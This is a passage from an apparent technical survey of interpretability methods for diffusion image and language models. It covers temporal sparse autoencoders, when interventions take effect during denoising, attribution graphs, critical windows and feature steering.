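Carried-over content also affects which features reduce an SAE's error most. If nothing faded, an addition of 4 at step 1 would appear in all five states, and omitting it would increase the squared error by $5 \times 4^2 = 80$. Omitting an equally large addition at step 5 would increase it by only 16. If the SAE can use only a few features at a time, training will therefore favour features that capture early changes.

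### Residualized temporal SAEs

Yeung and colleagues' solution, called ReSAE, removes the part of each activation that the previous one predicts. They first rescale the activations at each step, so that numbers with a large spread do not dominate. If $a_i$ is the rescaled activation at step $i$, they then fit a matrix $W_i$ and a vector $b_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{images}} \lVert a_i - W_i\,a_{i-1} - b_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W_i \rVert^2$$

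The second term discourages large weights. What the prediction misses is the *residual*:

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The SAE's input is the first activation followed by the five residuals, $(a_0, r_1, \ldots, r_5)$, with each part rescaled again. In the halving example, the residuals are $(0, 4, 0, 0, 0)$, so a feature that is nonzero at a single step is enough to represent them.

To see what a feature does to the activations themselves, they run the prediction forward. If $u_0, \ldots, u_5$ are the six parts of its direction, with the second rescaling undone, its trajectory is

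$$\phi_0 = u_0, \qquad \phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i$$

In the example, this turns $(0, 4, 0, 0, 0)$ back into $(0, 4, 2, 1, 0.5)$. The researcher can then see when the feature enters and how it persists.

In Stable Diffusion, the fitted predictions explain 67% of the variance in the later activations, compared with 57% when assuming that nothing changes from one retained step to the next. Each combination of the 64 positions and five transitions has its own matrix. Together, the matrices contain about 524 million numbers, almost nine times as many as the SAE. Fitting them still took less than one hour on a single graphics processor, while training all the SAEs in the study took about 672 hours.

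A network can compute something new at a step and still leave a small residual. If an animal's outline at one step reliably leads to fur at the next, a linear prediction may already account for the fur. No ReSAE feature would then mark the fur's appearance, although the network had to compute it. Huginn recomputes its answer from the input at every loop, which could easily look like storage under a method like ReSAE. The opposite error is also possible, because content that only a nonlinear rule could predict remains in the residual and looks new.

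### Reconstructing states or changes

ReSAE can also be described as an SAE for ordinary trajectories with a different measure of error. Let $L$ be the matrix that subtracts from each activation the prediction based on the previous one, and let $\Sigma$ hold the scales of the second rescaling. If $e$ is the error in the reconstructed trajectory, the error in the SAE's input is $\Sigma^{-1}Le$, because the constant terms cancel. Training therefore minimises

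$$\lVert \Sigma^{-1} L e \rVert^2 = e^\top L^\top \Sigma^{-2} L\, e$$

An SAE trained on raw trajectories minimises the same expression without $L$. In the halving example, leaving aside the rescaling, an error of $(0, 4, 2, 1, 0.5)$ gets a penalty of 21.25 by the raw measure and 16 by ReSAE's. An error of $(1, -1, 1, -1, 1)$ gets a penalty of 5 by the raw measure and 10 by ReSAE's. ReSAE thus penalises errors less than the raw measure does when they persist in the predicted pattern, and more when they jump from step to step.

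Yeung and colleagues trained both versions with 3,840 features, about 50 of them active per trajectory. The table shows what share of the variance the features explain in the first activation and in each later residual.

| Dictionary | First activation | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReSAE | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Raw trajectories | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

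The raw dictionary contains almost no information about late changes. It reconstructs the activations themselves better, explaining 0.58 of their variance to ReSAE's 0.47. Some of ReSAE's shortfall comes from running its predictions forward, since an error at one step carries over to all later ones. When Yeung and colleagues rebuilt each activation from the code and the *true* previous activation, ReSAE explained 0.76 of the variance and the raw dictionary 0.72. Most of that comes from the true previous activation, which explains 0.67 on its own.

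The raw dictionary is better for finding out what the state contains, and ReSAE is better for finding out when something changed. Researchers can't tell from reconstruction scores which dictionary is better in general. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 SAEs trained on one-step image models and found that some of the SAEs reconstructed activations accurately while using only a small part of their dictionaries.

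Scores from different studies are even harder to compare. Lei and Yao report that their shared dictionary leaves 40.0% of the variance unexplained, against 49.2% for Surkov and colleagues' separate dictionaries. But they ran the shared dictionary over 50 steps and the separate ones in their original one-step setting, so the two figures come from different activations.

### When ReSAE's features act

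Yeung and colleagues give each feature a *temporal profile* $\rho_{k,i}$, which measures how much the trajectory of feature $k$ departs from the linear prediction at transition $i$. For ReSAE, this is the size of $u_i$ after rescaling. A single transition accounts for at least 60% of the squared profile in 64% of ReSAE's features, compared with 4% of the raw dictionary's.

This measure favours ReSAE because it uses the same linear prediction as ReSAE's training. When Yeung and colleagues used plain differences between neighbouring steps instead, the figures were 59% and 37%. ReSAE's features remained more concentrated, but the gap was much smaller.

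A profile shows when a feature acts, but not whether the feature has a clear meaning. One early feature responds most strongly to images with a woman as the main subject, a middle one to house fronts with a lawn or driveway, and a late one to necklaces on display busts. Yeung and colleagues ranked late features by a fixed rule and kept eight, of which only the necklace feature had top images that all showed the same kind of object.

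### The prompt-switch test

Yeung and colleagues caused changes at known times to test whether a few features can show when a change happened. From a set that Surkov and colleagues had assembled, they took 290 pairs of prompts that differ in one visual aspect, such as a cat in one and a tiger in the other. For each pair, they generated one image from the first prompt. They then started again from the same noise four times, switching to the second prompt after about one, two, three or four fifths of the run, which gave 1,160 cases.

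They encoded both runs, averaged the difference between their codes over the edited object, and picked the five features whose strength had changed most. If $\Delta h_k$ is the change in feature $k$, they add up the five profiles, weighted by these changes:

$$E_i = \sum_{k\,\in\,\text{top five}} |\Delta h_k|\,\rho_{k,i}$$

The estimated switch time is the first transition where $E_i$ reaches half its maximum. For example, if the values for the four possible transitions were 0.2, 1.4, 2.0 and 0.6, the estimate would be the second transition.

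The estimate was correct in 60% of cases with ReSAE and 25% with the raw dictionary, the rate expected by chance. The raw dictionary assigned 98–99% of switches to the first transition regardless of when they happened, so it was right only for the quarter that happened there. As a control, Yeung and colleagues used the second prompt from the start, and ReSAE assigned 260 of those 290 changes to the first transition.

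The 60% figure depends a good deal on how they read the switch time from the features:

| Features used | Profile based on | Estimate | ReSAE | Raw trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five largest changes | Linear prediction | First to reach half the maximum | 60% | 25% |
| Five largest changes | Linear prediction | Maximum | 54% | 30% |
| Five largest changes | Plain differences | First to reach half the maximum | 46% | 25% |
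| Five chosen and weighted with a trained classifier | Linear prediction | Maximum | 36% | 25% |

The last row is the prespecified analysis. ReSAE does better than the raw dictionary in every row, so its advantage seems real, but 60% is the most favourable of these results.

Yeung and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to find the switch time from all the features. It was correct in 45% of cases with ReSAE and 31% with the raw dictionary. Early switches change the code more than late ones, so the classifier can partly rely on the size of the change. After they rescaled every code difference to the same length, accuracy rose to 54% with ReSAE and fell to 27% with the raw dictionary. The same test on the activations themselves gave 60%. ReSAE therefore adds no information about timing, but it makes much of the timing information in the activations readable from a small number of features.

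Those few features do not show what kind of edit took place. A classifier using five ReSAE features to recognise nine kinds of edit, such as a change of colour or background, scored 0.51 on average, where 0.5 is chance. Five features from the raw dictionary gave 0.55, which is not clearly better, and the activations themselves gave only 0.57.

### How the designs compare

On the same layer, Yeung and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary for each step's residuals and a single dictionary shared by all steps. The next table includes both. Accuracy is for the linear classifier, without rescaling the code differences.

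| Dictionary | Switch time, all features | Switch time, five features | Variance explained, activations | Variance explained, changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per step, on residuals | 63% | 42% | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Shared by all steps | 35% | 32% | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Raw trajectories | 31% | 33% | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| ReSAE | 45% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.31 |

Per-step dictionaries locate a switch best when the classifier can use all features. Each of their features exists at only one step, so the list of features that changed shows when the change happened. When the classifier can use only five features, they do about as well as ReSAE. Per-step dictionaries are probably the better choice for someone who only wants to know when a change happened, since ReSAE's advantage is that it can follow one feature through the whole run.

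ReSAE's lead over the raw dictionary also depends on the dictionary's size. When the classifier used all features, the lead was 19 percentage points for a dictionary of 1,920 features but only 2 points for one of 15,360, too small to distinguish from zero. The classifier was trained on only 1,160 cases, which may be too few for so many inputs. When it used five features, ReSAE was ahead at every dictionary size.

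Doubling the number of retained steps quadruples the size of the SAE if the number of features grows in proportion to the input. Because ReSAE keeps only six of the 50 steps, it can date a change only to within about ten denoising steps. Yeung and colleagues tested only switches that happened exactly at retained steps, not between them. They also trained only one model of each kind and studied a single layer.

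### A diffusion transformer and a TIDE-style dictionary

Yeung and colleagues repeated the test on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates images from a class label instead of a prompt. They kept five of its 25 steps and used the same linear prediction for all image positions, because separate ones overfit the training images. For comparison, they trained a TIDE-style SAE, which shares one dictionary across steps and gives the encoder the step number. Both SAEs had 33.2 million parameters and about 50 active features per trajectory, and they reconstructed the activations about equally well.

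This time they took 500 pairs of classes and switched from one class to the other at one of three steps, so chance is 33%. With five features, the comparison they had specified in advance, ReSAE located the switch in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style SAE in 54%. With all features, the figures were 80% and 51%.

But the size of the code change alone does better than any of these. A classifier given only this number was correct in about 85% of cases for ReSAE and 90% for the TIDE-style SAE. After Yeung and colleagues removed the size, the two performed equally well with five features, but ReSAE still did much better with all features. The experiment shows that ReSAE also works on a transformer, but a simpler measurement would have dated these changes more accurately.

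### Do the features cause what they mark?

In the prompt-switch test, the researchers change the prompt and observe the features. The test doesn't show that changing a feature would change the image, and Yeung and colleagues say the causal role of their features remains an open question.

They did try to steer images from one prompt towards another by taking the whole difference between the two prompts' codes, translating it back into activations and adding it. At the same amount of visible change, ReSAE did about as well as the other dictionaries, and about as well as adding the difference between the activations directly, with no dictionary. Because this test uses every feature that differs, it gives little information about any single feature.

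There is more causal evidence for features of shared dictionaries. Lei and Yao took 139 cases in which a nudity detector flagged SDXL's images. When they suppressed ten features in each of four blocks, the detector flagged only one image. Because they suppressed the features at every denoising step, the result can't show at which steps the features mattered.

Suppressing features can damage the image in other ways. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that several SAEs located objects reliably. But using the SAEs' features to remove an object often produced visible artifacts and activations unlike any the model normally has. They got cleaner results by using the SAE only to find the object, then overwriting the activations at those positions with activations from elsewhere in the same image. So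 if an object disappears when researchers suppress a feature, the object may have depended on that feature, or the unusual activations may have disrupted the image more generally.

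## When an intervention on an image generator takes effect

To find out when a feature affects an image, researchers have to intervene during only one part of the denoising run.

### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues first asked how early they could predict, without intervening, where objects would end up in an image. They generated images from 40,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.4 and used other vision models to outline and name the objects. They labeled an SAE feature with an object's name if the area where the feature was active overlapped enough with the object. To predict where a church would appear, they turned the labels of the most active features at each location into a word vector, then marked the locations whose vector was close to the one for "church".

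A prediction's score is the area it shares with the real object divided by the total area the two cover. If each covers ten squares and they share five, the score is 5/15, or 0.33. The average score over 5,000 test prompts was about 0.26 at the first denoising step, when the model's own estimate of the finished picture shows nothing recognisable. Scores rose until about the middle of the run and then levelled off. Part of the 0.26 could come from easy cases, such as objects that fill most of the picture or prompts that mention a background.

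Other models also settle their layout early. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the outlines of large objects in the activations of Stable Diffusion 2 and 3.5 within the first 20–30% of the run. *CAST* (2026) measures how well the model's estimate of the finished picture matches the prompt. The match improves steeply at first, then flattens after 11% of the run in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% in FLUX.2-dev.

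### Moving objects and changing style

To test whether the layout can still change, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be what a middle block of the network adds at location $(i,j)$, and let $f_c$ be the directions of the features labelled with the object. They replace $\Delta_{ij}$ with

$$\Delta_{ij} + \beta \sum_c f_c \ \text{ inside the quarter}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} - \sum_c f_c \ \text{ outside it}$$

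The strength $\beta$ also scales with how active the SAE's features are at that location. Each style edit adds a single feature's direction everywhere, using a feature for cartoons, beach scenes or paintings.

Each edit was applied during the first 40%, the next 40% or the last 20% of the run. Placement succeeds if the centre of the object lies in the chosen quarter of the image, so chance is 25%. A style edit succeeds if it makes the image more similar to the feature's label words, according to a model that compares images with text. The last column shows how much the style edit changes the image's appearance.

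| Stage | Object in chosen quarter | Style edit succeeds | Rise in similarity | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

Early style edits changed the image most, but they rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style. Late edits altered only fine texture. In the middle stage, an attempt to move a large book left it in place and turned a teacup in the target area into a second book. The style results here come from the paper's table, because its text swaps the early and late success rates.

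The comparison between stages is not entirely fair. For placement, $\beta$ was 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 in the late stage, and the late stage had half as many steps as the others. The researchers matched the early and late style features to the middle ones only by label, so poor matches could partly explain the weaker early and late results. Any rise in similarity also counts as a success, so even random changes to the image might succeed about half the time.

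Evidence from a different kind of intervention supports the same order. *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement* (2026) gives the model a reference picture during only part of the run. A reference given early mainly affects layout and colour, one given midway affects content and style, and one given late adds texture and fine detail.

### How early must a style enter?

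In *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about style. They start with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person" and switch partway through generation to "a realistic photo of an old person". They then use a vision-language model to check whether the person in the final image looks old. They repeat this for about 800 concept descriptions in five models, trying the switch at every step.

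Style, weather, season, colour and time of day appeared in the image only if they were added to the prompt early in generation, while age and gender could be added later. The timing also depended on the model and the scene, and unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added especially early.

Sammani and colleagues switch the prompt for the rest of the run, while Tinaz and colleagues edit only one stage. Sammani and colleagues therefore measure the latest point at which a switch still leaves enough steps to produce the concept. This difference alone doesn't explain the conflict, because if the middle steps controlled style, a switch just before them should still work. A more likely explanation is that the two studies require different amounts of change. Turning a half-finished photo into a passable painting may require an early start, but adding a cartoon-like texture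 that slightly raises a similarity score may not.

### Tracing what drives a feature

None of these experiments identifies the computation inside a step, but Mazur and colleagues trace it in FLUX.1 schnell, which needs only four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks process the image and the prompt in separate streams, each with its own MLPs, and the streams exchange information only through attention.

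In the first 16 of these blocks, they replace each MLP with a *transcoder*, the step-conditioned network mentioned earlier. It takes the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of 49,152.

A graph explains one target feature, such as one for cat eyes, at one image position and one step. The researchers run the model once and freeze its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation layers and the transcoders' errors. With the set of active features also held fixed, everything between one feature and the next is linear. The contribution of a source feature to the target's input is then

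$$A = z\,(g \odot m)^\top d$$

Here $z$ is the source feature's activation, $d$ is the direction it writes, and $m$ is the factor by which the model scales that MLP's output at this step. The gradient $g$ measures how strongly the target responds to a change where the source writes. If $z$ is 2 and the rest of the product is 1.5, the source contributes 3. All contributions, including those from transcoder errors and the raw inputs, sum exactly to the target's input minus a constant.

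Mazur and colleagues then trace the strongest sources back in the same way, with up to 1,000 backward passes per graph, which takes about 40 minutes. The pruned graphs are far from complete. For targets in the image stream, features account for 46% of the target's value, and transcoder errors and unexplored branches account for 30%. When they ablated sources in the original model, the predicted and actual effects had an average rank correlation of 0.68. That is good enough to suggest hypotheses, which they test by intervening while the model generates an image.

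### From the prompt to the image

Graphs for 20 image-stream targets at each of the four steps (80 in total) show how the computation changes over the run. The text stream's share of attribution falls from 89.9% at the first step to 5.4% at the last. Connections between the two streams fall from 14.9% to 2.0% of all connections. All 20 targets become more image-driven between the first step and the last.

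They tested this pattern by suppressing the text-stream features for "cat" on 12 cat prompts, with three random starting points each. Suppressing the features during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 images, while doing so during the last two steps removed it from none. Annotators judged the images without knowing which condition each came from.

Suppression here means multiplying the features' activations by −30, a much stronger change than setting them to zero. Some of the early effect could come from these extreme values, although the same multiplier had no effect on the cat at late steps. With 36 images, the true late removal rate could still plausibly be as high as about 8%.

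### Graphs that stop at the end of a step

Each graph covers a single step, so it has no connections between steps. The partly denoised image passes from one step to the next, but in the next step's graph it is only an input:

```
step 1:  prompt -> text features -> image features -> ... -> partly denoised image

|

(in no graph)              |

v
step 2:  prompt -> text features -> image features <- ... <- noisy image input
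```

If the prompt creates a cat's outline at the first step, that outline counts as part of the image in the graph for the last step. The 5.4% text share is therefore only the prompt's contribution within the last step, which is closer to a direct effect than to a total effect. The prompt may still have caused the cat as a whole. Connecting the graphs would also require tracing the 38 later blocks that produce each step's output, which Mazur and colleagues' transcoders don't cover.

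The cat features mattered in most images when the researchers suppressed them earlier, so the late result doesn't show that they are irrelevant. The model may also still be using information about cats at that point, since the experiment left the cat features in the image stream alone. The annotators judged only whether the cat was still there, so the late text features might still affect its fur or the shape of its ears.

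The features have a large effect in one half of the run and no detectable effect in the other. Averaging the early and late conditions would give a removal rate of 36%, which a reader would mistake for a moderate effect.

Sums over positions can hide cancellation, just as sums over steps can. An image-stream graph starts with about 10,000 points, so Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's contributions over all positions, which reduces the number of points about twelvefold. They keep a map of where each feature is active, but the map doesn't record whether the feature's contribution there was positive or negative. They don't think cancellation greatly affected the targets they studied.

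### Matching steps by noise level

FLUX.1 dev has the same architecture as FLUX.1 schnell but takes 50 steps instead of 4, so the same step number can mean different noise levels in the two models. Schnell finishes the image at its fourth step, while dev is still working on almost pure noise at that step. Comparing equal fractions of the run doesn't fix this, because models reduce noise at different rates.

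A better scale is the noise level $\sigma$, the share of noise in the mixture that the network receives:

$$x_\sigma = (1-\sigma)\,x_0 + \sigma\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ is pure noise. Mazur and colleagues matched three models on this scale. The table shows the share of attribution that comes from the image stream, with steps numbered from 0.

| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell (4 steps) | FLUX.1 dev (50 steps) | SD3.5-medium (40 steps) |
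|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 0: 10.1% | step 0: 22.1% | step 0: 8.5% |
| about 0.75 | step 1: 71.4% | step 19: 80.4% | step 20: 31.0% |
| about 0.5 | step 2: 88.9% | step 33: 89.2% | step 29: 43.8% |
| about 0.25 | step 3: 94.6% | step 42: 93.9% | step 35: 63.9% |

The two FLUX models give similar results at the two lower noise levels. Stable Diffusion 3.5 relies on the prompt for longer. At the lowest noise level, 17.2% of its attribution still comes directly from the encoded prompt, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models. Two models at the same noise level may therefore be at different stages of their computation. The researchers did not repeat the cat experiment on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and late suppression might well have some effect there.

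The steps are unevenly spaced by design. *LINA* (2025) describes how Stable Diffusion 3.5 shifts its schedule towards high noise, where it fixes the structure of the image. If $\tau$ is the fraction of the run that remains, the usual shift is

$$\sigma = \frac{s\,\tau}{1+(s-1)\,\tau}$$

With $s = 3$, the noise level halfway through the run is $1.5/2 = 0.75$, which matches step 20 of 40 in the table. High-resolution images need a larger shift because many neighbouring pixels carry the same coarse structure, which helps it survive more noise. The same $\sigma$ can therefore leave different amounts of coarse structure visible at different resolutions.

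Older diffusion models mix image and noise in other proportions, but we can convert their timesteps to $\sigma$ by matching the ratio of noise to image. Step 500 of 1,000 in Ho and colleagues' schedule corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 0.77, so the halfway point is still mostly noise. The middle stage in Tinaz and colleagues' experiment runs from about 0.70 to 0.36, while the first two steps of FLUX.1 schnell take $\sigma$ from 1 to 0.5, so "early" in one study overlaps with "middle" in the other. In another of Mazur and colleagues' examples, suppressing watercolour features during the first two steps removed the style, but suppressing them during the last two did not. Given the overlap, this result is compatible with a style that forms in the middle stage.

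The spacing of steps also affects averages taken over steps. Suppose a component has an effect of 1 at every step where the noise level is above 0.75, and no effect afterwards. The component then acts on 1 of 4 steps in schnell, 19 of 50 in dev and 20 of 40 in Stable Diffusion 3.5, so its mean effect is 0.25, 0.38 and 0.50 respectively, although it behaves identically in all three. Weighting each step by how much it lowers the noise level gives about 0.25 for all three models.

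This correction doesn't make single-step effects comparable between schnell and dev. The first step of schnell covers the same range of noise as 19 steps of dev, so when a component is ablated at only one of those 19, the other 18 can still compensate. Ablating the component at all 19 would be a fairer comparison.

### Critical windows

A *critical window* is a short part of the run in which the model settles one property of the image. *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) defines it with an experiment in which the researcher adds noise to a picture of a cat, has the model denoise it, and checks whether the result is still a cat. It will be if the researcher adds little noise, but with a great deal of noise the model in effect starts again and may no longer produce a cat. The critical window is the range of noise levels over which the outcome changes. Because the experiment adds fresh noise,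 it also works with deterministic samplers, where restarting from a saved intermediate state would reproduce the same image.

Suppose each image is a single number. Half of them lie near 20 and half near −20, both with a standard deviation of 1. In Li and Chen's model of noising, adding noise for a time $t$ moves the centres to $m = 20e^{-t}$ and $-m$ and leaves the spread at 1. A noised value $x$ came from the upper cluster with probability

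$$P(\text{upper} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2mx}}$$

A perfect model returns it there with the same probability. Averaging over values that started in the upper cluster gives the following:

| Noising time $t$ | Upper centre $m$ | Chance of returning to the upper cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.36 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.71 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 77% |
| 4 | 0.37 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.13 | 51% |

Denoising proceeds from the bottom of this table to the top. The choice of cluster is almost entirely undecided at $t = 5$ and almost settled at $t = 2$. The window is centred near $\ln 20 \approx 3$. Moving the clusters to 2,000 and −2,000 would shift the window by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ but leave its width unchanged, because the chance of returning depends only on $m$.

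*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) proves that for two such clusters the window's width doesn't depend on the number of dimensions either. The paper's general theorem makes no assumption about the shape of the data, so its limits on the window are looser. With an error tolerance of 0.1, the formulas for this example place the window between 1.6 and 6.0.

The example also shows why an intervention's timing matters. Adding 1 to a value of 0 at $t = 3$ raises its chance of ending in the upper cluster from 50% to 88%. At $t = 5$, the same push raises it only to 57%. At $t = 1$, a typical value in the upper cluster is about 7.4, and subtracting 1 has practically no effect on its chance of ending there. A brief push can therefore come too early or too late. A prompt switch can't come too early in this sense, because the new prompt still applies when the window arrives. This fits Sammani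 and colleagues' finding that earlier switches never did worse on average.

When clusters contain smaller clusters, Li and Chen prove that a model's output settles into one of the most widely separated groups first. If two layouts are ten times as far apart as two textures, the windows in which layout and texture settle are $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ apart in noising time. This would explain why layout comes before detail, provided that layouts are further apart than textures in the space where the model works. The theory assumes a perfect model and known clusters, so it can't predict the noise level at which FLUX.1's output settles on a cat.

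Finding that level requires testing more than two conditions. Mazur and colleagues' results imply that by a noise level of about 0.5 the text features no longer affect whether the cat appears, but they don't show whether the effect fades gradually or stops all at once. Sammani and colleagues get more detail by comparing the switching times at which a concept appears in 70% and in 50% of images. The two times are close together for style, weather and time of day, which suggests narrow windows. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because averaging many sharp transitions at different times also produces a gradual curve.

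Testing every noise level for every feature would take a lot of computation. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (2026) proves, for an idealised Gaussian case, that a scan from high noise to low can locate the critical window by stopping once a test statistic falls far enough. In a trained image model, a researcher could first run a similar coarse scan, then intervene at closely spaced noise levels only around the point where the outcome starts to change.

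## Language models that write by denoising

Image generators remove a little noise from every pixel at each step. Diffusion language models need another kind of noise, because a word can't be slightly noisy. In *masked diffusion*, adding noise means replacing words with blanks. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes this method as the basis of most open-source diffusion language models. LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion) learn to fill in text in which a random share of the tokens is blank. Their attention runs in both directions, so they can fill a blank using words that come after it.

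To write, the model starts with nothing but blanks. At each step it predicts a word for every blank, keeps some of the predictions (often the most confident ones), and leaves the other positions blank. Here is an invented run:

```
position       1    2        3    4     5    6     7
start          __   __       __   __    __   __    __
after step 1   The  __       __   __    __   __    .
after step 2   The  capital  __   __    is   __    .
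after step 3   The  capital  of   Peru  is   __    .
after step 4   The  capital  of   Peru  is   Lima  .
```

At step 4, an attention head might carry information from "Peru" to position 6, where it helps produce "Lima". At step 1, the head could not do this because "Peru" had not been filled in yet. If the model had filled in "Lima" first, the same head might have carried information from "Lima" to help produce "Peru". The head cannot change "The" at step 4, because position 1 is already settled.

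A component's effect therefore needs two indices, $E(t,i)$ for step $t$ and position $i$, and a record of whether position $i$ is settled. Averaging over positions can mislead. Suppose a component contributes 1 at every blank and 0 at every settled position. The four steps begin with 7, 5, 3 and 1 blanks, so its average over positions falls from 1.00 to 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14. The average would make the component seem to act mainly in early steps, although it has the same effect at every blank throughout the run.

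### Only the text survives a step

In a basic masked model, only the partly filled text passes from one step to the next, and the network recomputes all its activations at each step. An ablation at one step can therefore affect later steps only by changing which words the model fills in or where it puts them.

Suppose a component is necessary for choosing the city. In the run above, ablating it at any of steps 1 to 3 might change nothing, while ablating it at step 4 loses "Lima". Its single-step effects would then be 0, 0, 0 and 1. In a run that settles the city at step 2, they would be 0, 1, 0 and 0. Averaging the two runs by step number gives 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which matches neither run. Counting steps from the one where the position settles gives an effect of 1 at that step in both runs. This is the same remedy as aligning looped models by their progress through a task.

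### DLM-Scope

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Dream and LLaDA. They masked a random share of the tokens in ordinary text, ran the network once, and recorded the residual stream at six layers. Each SAE has about 16,000 features and covers every masking rate. They trained one version, Mask-SAE, only on masked positions and the other, Unmask-SAE, only on visible tokens.

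At a blank, the network has to predict the word from context, while at a visible word it already has that word's vector. The two SAEs may therefore learn different features, with no built-in correspondence between them. To follow a concept at one position before and after the model fills it in, a researcher would have to match features between the SAEs, as with separate dictionaries for separate steps of an image model. The training data also differ from real runs because their blanks are chosen at random, while in a real run the visible words depend on which positions the model has already filled in.

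Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction usually makes a language model's predictions worse. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, the replacement sometimes improved predictions when few features were active. This improvement was much weaker or absent in ordinary language models. Wang and colleagues don't establish the cause.

They then steered the models by adding a feature's direction $v_f$ to the residual stream at each of 30 denoising steps:

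$$X_k' = X_k + \alpha\,m_f\,s_k\,v_f^\top$$

Here $X_k$ holds the activations at step $k$, $\alpha$ is the steering strength, and $m_f$ sets the scale for the feature. The vector $s_k$ is 1 at each position to be steered and 0 elsewhere. They steered all positions in Dream and only the still-blank positions in LLaDA.

The steering score is the gain in the intended concept plus 0.3 times the relative fall in perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. The table compares Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model with the same number of layers.

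| Layer | Qwen | Dream, Unmask-SAE | Dream, Mask-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream does better at most layers, and much better at the last one. But each position in Dream gets 30 pushes, while Qwen processes each token once, so using the same range of $\alpha$ doesn't equalise the total push. The higher scores could come from the repeated pushes rather than better features.

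### What steering at every step leaves unknown

These are the effects of pushing at every step, so a high score doesn't show what a push at any single step would do. One push at the right step might have been enough, or the concept might need pushes throughout. Some pushes might only have made the text less fluent.

Steering only the blanks also means that some positions are steered more times than others. In the example above, "The" would be steered once and "Lima" four times. Steering all positions would steer both words four times, but three of those times would come after "The" had been chosen, when steering it could still affect other words through attention. Because Wang and colleagues used one rule for Dream and the other for LLaDA, their results can't show which rule is better.

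More steps do not necessarily make the effect of steering stronger. In one example, Dream was steered with a feature for words such as "upper" and "lower". With 10 steps the text kept repeating such words, but with 50 it mentioned a limit only briefly. This is a single example, but it is a reason not to assume that the total effect is the sum of the steering applied at each step.

A second experiment tracked features without intervening. Dream answered 800 GSM8K questions, taking 128 steps for each and filling in one token per step. It solved 8% when it filled positions in random order, and 56% and 59% with two rules that favour confident predictions. Under those two rules, features at blank positions changed early and then stabilised, while deep-layer features kept changing after a position was filled. A filled position can therefore still take part in the computation, as its representation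 adjusts to new tokens around it. The strongest feature at each position mostly stayed the same under all three rules.

### Steering at selected steps

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) recorded when features for topic, sentiment and style grew during generation. In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, half of the growth in topic features came within 22 of 1,024 steps, while sentiment features took 232 steps to reach half of their growth. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the run. In Dream, all growth came in the last quarter. These models share no common timing, unlike image generators, which tend to settle layout before detail.

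They then steered most strongly during the part of the run where a feature grew fastest. In MDLM, this concentrated steering led classifiers to give the intended attribute an average confidence of 89.1%, compared with 89.5% for steering at every step. Perplexity was 46.0 without steering, 59.7 with concentrated steering, and 86.3 with steering at every step. In LLaDA, concentrated steering produced more fluent text than steering at every step, but confidence fell from 95.0% to 84.8%. At equal confidence, concentrated steering gave better text in 82% of comparisons across the four models they tested.

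Many of the pushes in uniform steering therefore seem unnecessary. But a feature's growth at a step doesn't prove that the feature affects the text there, and Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah treat growth as a plausible stand-in for sensitivity to steering. A useful control would concentrate the same total push on the wrong steps.

*Steering Without Breaking* also applied the logit lens at every layer and step. By the last step, the lens on MDLM's final layer agreed with the finished text at 86.9% of positions. At positions that were still blank, agreement was only 53.1%. The overall figure is higher because it includes words that are already visible, which are easy to decode.

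### Roles that depend on what is visible

A component's role can also depend on which words the model has already filled in. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, hid the subject and object of a factual statement from LLaDA, then restored internal states from a run where the subject was visible. Restoring the first layer's attention recovered 24% of the lost probability of the right answer, restoring the next eight MLPs recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

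In their account, the first layer's attention brings the wording of the relation ("the capital of") to the visible subject, and the MLPs then look up the fact there. When they made the object visible instead, the same layers did the lookup at the object's position. In the example, the lookup would happen at whichever of "Peru" and "Lima" the model had written first. Someone who recorded only position 4 could conclude that these MLPs matter in some runs and not in others.

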